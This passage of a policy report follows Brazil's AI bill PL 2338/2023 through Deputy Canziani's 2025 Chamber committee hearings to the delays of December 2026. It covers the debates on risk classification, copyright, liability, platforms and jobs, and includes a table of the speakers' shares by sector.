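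The Senate text would give the applicant much stronger protection, because it classes recruitment as high-risk. She could demand an explanation, contest the score and ask for a person to review it. Before the tool was used, the company and its supplier would have had to test it, take steps against discriminatory bias and ensure an impact assessment was done, each according to its role. Penalising career breaks could count as indirect discrimination, since this seemingly neutral criterion puts mothers at a disadvantage. Because recruitment has no sector regulator, the ANPD could investigate and impose a fine.

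To win damages, she would normally have to show that the rejection harmed her. Whether she must also show fault would depend on the Civil Code and on how the court judged the system's risk and autonomy. If she could not reasonably obtain the evidence, the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the company. None of this would guarantee her the job, because a human reviewer might lawfully prefer another candidate.

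The company's best defence might be that the software was not high-risk. The Senate text exempts tools that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the decision. Software that only converts applications into a common format could qualify. A ranking that determines whose application a recruiter reads almost certainly influences the decision, even if a person signs the rejection letter.

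## What did she do and argue as chair of the 2025 committee on PL 2338/2023?

Hugo Motta, the Speaker of the Chamber, created the special committee on 4 April 2025, with 34 full members and 34 alternates (Congresso em Foco, 2025). A month later he scheduled its opening for 20 May and chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). Canziani, then in the PSD, chaired four months of hearings. In public she questioned the cost and scope of the Senate's bill, but she seldom said what wording she wanted.

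### The hearings

The committee discussed its work plan on 27 May. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled ten hearings from June to September, followed by seminars in Brazil's five regions and one on regulation abroad. Ribeiro was to finish his report by 25 November, and the committee was to vote by the end of the year. The plan called for mixed panels so that members would hear opposing views. Members could request witnesses. The first request on a list published by Capital Digital (2025) was for a hearing on competitiveness, with guests from the National Confederation of Industry, an AI association, the central bank, the OECD and the export agency.

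Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, a study for Data Privacy Brasil, sorted the outside speakers at eleven hearings by sector:

| Date (2025) | Subject | Government | Companies | Civil society | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
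| 17 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 29% | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 6 August | Governance | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| 12 August | Competitiveness | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 19 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 26 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | 17% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
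| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 16 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 30 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 43% | 29% | 0% | 29% |

Companies had the largest overall share, 33.1%, ahead of government with 27.7% and civil society with 21.6%. The study gives academics 15%, but its figures for the eleven hearings average 17.6%, which would bring the four shares to 100%. It leaves out a hearing on 10 September about journalism and copyright, where five of the seven speakers came from associations and non-profit groups. Adding that hearing would raise civil society to about 26% and lower companies to about 30%.

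Canziani had promised a plural debate and largely delivered one over the whole cycle, but individual hearings were less balanced. No civil society group spoke on competitiveness or infrastructure, while companies supplied only a fifth of the speakers at the first two copyright hearings. Rodrigues and colleagues did not check whether every group that presented itself as civil society was independent of business. Their employer, Data Privacy Brasil, also had a stake in the bill. Its co-director Bruno Bioni had helped write the jurists' draft, and in October 2025 it sent the committee's advisers its own proposed wording (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). This stake matters little for a count of speakers, because the speaker lists are public.

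In May, Canziani had wanted the hearings organised by sector, but the committee organised them by regulatory problem. That suits a general law, because its definition of AI has to work for a farm as well as a hospital. Some speakers still raised sector issues, including a proposal to allow AI in health care only after formal proof that it works. The regional seminars, which began on 10 October, came closer to her original idea. At the first one, she said they would explore "success cases" of AI in Brazil, which are likely to teach deputies more about AI's benefits than about how it fails.

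### Small developers and risk

Canziani explained her views most fully to Congresso em Foco on 7 May, before the hearings began. She credited the Senate with many advances and named risk management and copyright as the two main points for review. She was concerned that small and medium developers might be unable to afford to comply with such a complex law.

On 26 May she told Correio Braziliense that the law should protect individual and collective rights without blocking innovation (*Entre a inovação e o limite*, 2025). In the same article, Senator Marcos Pontes called the bill extremely harmful to Brazil's scientific and economic development. Luciano Zucco, the opposition leader in the Chamber, saw regulation as part of a left-wing plan to control political communication.

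The Senate text already allows lighter rules for startups. Renan Gaya, an official at the Ministry of Management, acknowledged this on 16 September and asked the committee to extend the same treatment to small municipalities. *Informação Técnica*, a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), reports that Jonathan Goudinho of IBM replied that these provisions were generic and depended on later regulation. IBM is a large company, but his point supports Canziani's concern, because a startup cannot base its plans on lighter rules that a regulator has yet to define.

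In the interview, she did not say which risk-management duties she would change. Gaya proposed a specific change that would tighten the bill by making the preliminary risk assessment, which the senators had made optional, compulsory again. The assessment would be simple, and the authorities would have two years to settle the method. Making it compulsory could even help small firms, which would learn early whether the heavier duties applied to them.

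Gaya also wanted looser rules for the state. In essential services, he would treat a system as high-risk only if it was highly autonomous and determined the final decision. Citizens would have a right to human review only when the decision was fully automated. If an official relied on a program to refuse someone a benefit, that person would get an explanation but no right to human review, much as under the LGPD.

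### Copyright

Canziani questioned whether copyright belonged in an AI law. Carla Egydio of Ajor, an association of 155 digital news outlets, argued that it did, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the transcript of the 10 September hearing. She said generative AI depends on protected works, so a law without the copyright chapter would be weak or incomplete and would leave the dispute to the courts. She also addressed the worry about small developers, saying that the main users of journalists' work were large foreign companies that could afford to pay, and that the state could help small Brazilian firms by licensing a library of content for them. This is a good answer on copyright costs, though small firms would still have to pay for testing and documentation.

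To show what was at stake for performers, Victor Drummond of Interartis, which represents actors, said that 1,200 of its 3,000 artists had asked it for money during the pandemic. He supported the Senate's provisions on compensation and thought a collective body could distribute the payments.

Sérgio Branco of ITS Rio made the most detailed case for caution. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors who object to a use of their work must rely on the law of the country where the use takes place. If Brazil makes training expensive, a company can train its model in a country that requires no payment and then offer it to Brazilians. Brazilian authors would receive nothing, and Brazil would lose the chance to develop competitive models. Branco preferred to allow text and data mining freely, with payment where owners had opted out or put their work behind a paywall.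 He also noted that the bill pays rights holders, who are not always the authors.

João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, replied that training could move abroad under an opt-out system too. Rights holders in Europe had told him that opting out did not work because they had so little bargaining power against the technology companies. He said that OpenAI still collected content from Folha de S.Paulo, a newspaper that was suing it, 45,000 times a month despite the paper's paywall. Brant's reply weakens the case for opting out, but Branco's warning is still reasonable, because higher training costs in Brazil would increase the incentive to train elsewhere.

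Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Catholic university PUC-SP, pointed out a technical gap in the bill's disclosure rule. A developer can list the works used to train a model, but many chatbots now also search the web when a user asks a question, and nobody can list those pages in advance. However, live search makes it easier to identify the sources of an answer afterwards, and so to pay them.

Canziani chaired much of this hearing without taking a side on copyright. She told representatives of an intellectual property association that she and Ribeiro would weigh their contributions carefully. Ribeiro said he feared that developers would license famous works and leave out small creators, and he admitted that he did not know how to deal with search engines.

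The dispute was still open in August 2026, when specialists and government representatives at a debate called for a law that protects journalism and copyright without preventing innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

### Liability and platforms

In May 2025 Canziani said that the Civil Code, the Consumer Protection Code and the LGPD already dealt with many questions about AI, so Congress did not necessarily need new rules on liability. Her 2021 text had favoured fault-based liability as the guideline for future rules. Her 2025 position was closer to the Senate's bill, which also relies on existing law but makes it easier for some victims to prove their case.

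Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, are a hard case for existing law. Brant argued that a social network may not know that a video is fraudulent, but a generative system receives the request to make it. He wanted AI companies to bear some responsibility when their systems produce criminal deepfakes of public figures or brands. Ribeiro stressed that there is always a person behind the prompt. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, agreed that users should answer for what they make, but pointed out that developers can block some of it, such as sexual images of children. A victim might be able to sue a developer under the existing codes, but only after the harm, whereas Barbosa wanted developers to have a duty to prevent it.

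Canziani was firmest in refusing to let the committee regulate social media platforms through this bill. Barbosa disagreed and asked the deputies to delete article 77, which leaves the regulation of AI for content moderation and recommendation to a separate law, and to classify those systems as high-risk. She said platforms could keep using them but would have to do more to reduce the harm. Her case was strong on substance, since the systems that choose what people see are among the most widely used forms of AI.

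The case for Canziani's limit was mainly political. Pedro Uczai, a PT deputy, thought it was hard to discuss AI without discussing social networks, but suggested dealing with AI first so the committee could make progress. Brant also advised keeping disinformation out of the bill. Alexandre Amorim, head of the state data-processing company Serpro, thought a separate law on online content was appropriate but warned that delay in passing one also creates uncertainty.

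### Digital literacy and jobs

When Congresso em Foco asked whether the bill should address unemployment, Canziani pointed to digital literacy and said that people should see AI as a partner. She said that a head of medicine at Stanford had told her that doctors would regain the closer bond they once had with patients. AI would support diagnosis and record-keeping, she said, while people concentrated on what only they can do. She also cited Hand Talk, an app that translates into Brazilian sign language.

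Fenaj, the national journalists' federation, was less hopeful. Its representative, Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos, told the committee that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18%, and he wanted the bill to protect employment. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so his figures are better evidence of a weakened profession than of the effects of AI.

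Egydio offered more direct evidence from search engines, which now answer questions with summaries. She cited research in which about 40% of people clicked on none of the links. An AI assistant may save a doctor time, but a news site loses readers when people read a summary of its reporting instead of visiting. Ribeiro replied that job losses come from changes in society and do not depend on regulation. His example was the ride-hailing and delivery apps Uber and iFood, which people adopted long before legislators tried to regulate them. His reply does not settle whether the law should make AI companies pay for the work they use.

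Education is also a limited safeguard. Barbosa noted that a deepfake can hurt its victim even when labelled, so teaching people to recognise one would not undo all the damage. Zucco wanted digital education in place of restrictions, while Canziani treated it as one part of a law that would also impose them.

### The 2021 text and general-purpose models

In the May interview Canziani called her 2021 text the product of a transitional period. She said some of its ideas, such as digital literacy, could still be useful, but she did not propose reviving it. The timing explains why the text had nothing specific on generative AI, but not why it lacked fines or firm duties for high-risk systems, since the European proposal of April 2021 already contained both.

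The committee heard detailed arguments about general-purpose models. Goudinho thought the bill's duties were too heavy for open and free models. He said a company that sells access to a language model may not know whether a customer will use it in a shop or to diagnose patients, so it should give customers the information they need to assess the risk themselves. Some speakers compared the model to an engine and the finished system to a car, and wanted different rules for each. Virgílio Almeida, a professor emeritus at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted researchers to have access to samples of training data so they could find new risks.

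Canziani did not discuss duties for these models or catastrophic risks from AI in the May interview. While chairing on 10 September, she said that AI, like any new technology, combined many opportunities and many risks, and that she hoped the human capacity to create, feel and love would guide the committee. She may have addressed duties for these models or catastrophic risks in other sessions she chaired.

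### The bill up to December 2026

The hearings ended three weeks late, and Ribeiro missed his November 2025 deadline by many months. On 9 June 2026, Motta ruled out a vote that week because the report was unfinished, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Motta also cited a blocked voting agenda and the need for talks with the Senate. Correio do Povo also reported the delay in *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026).

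Other deputies went ahead with narrower proposals. On 23 June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI. The bill provides for human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote on PL 2338/2023 until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber considers attached bills together, so Ribeiro's report must address them too.

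By early December 2026 there was no news of a finished report or a vote. It is also unclear whether Canziani was still chair, because she had left the PSD for União Brasil, and deputies who change party can lose the committee seats they held through the old one. Congress's ordinary sittings end on 22 December, and the committee dissolves when the legislature ends on 31 January 2027. For the Chamber to vote before the recess, Ribeiro would have to present a text within days, and party leaders would have to rush it through the committee or take it straight to the floor under the urgency procedure.
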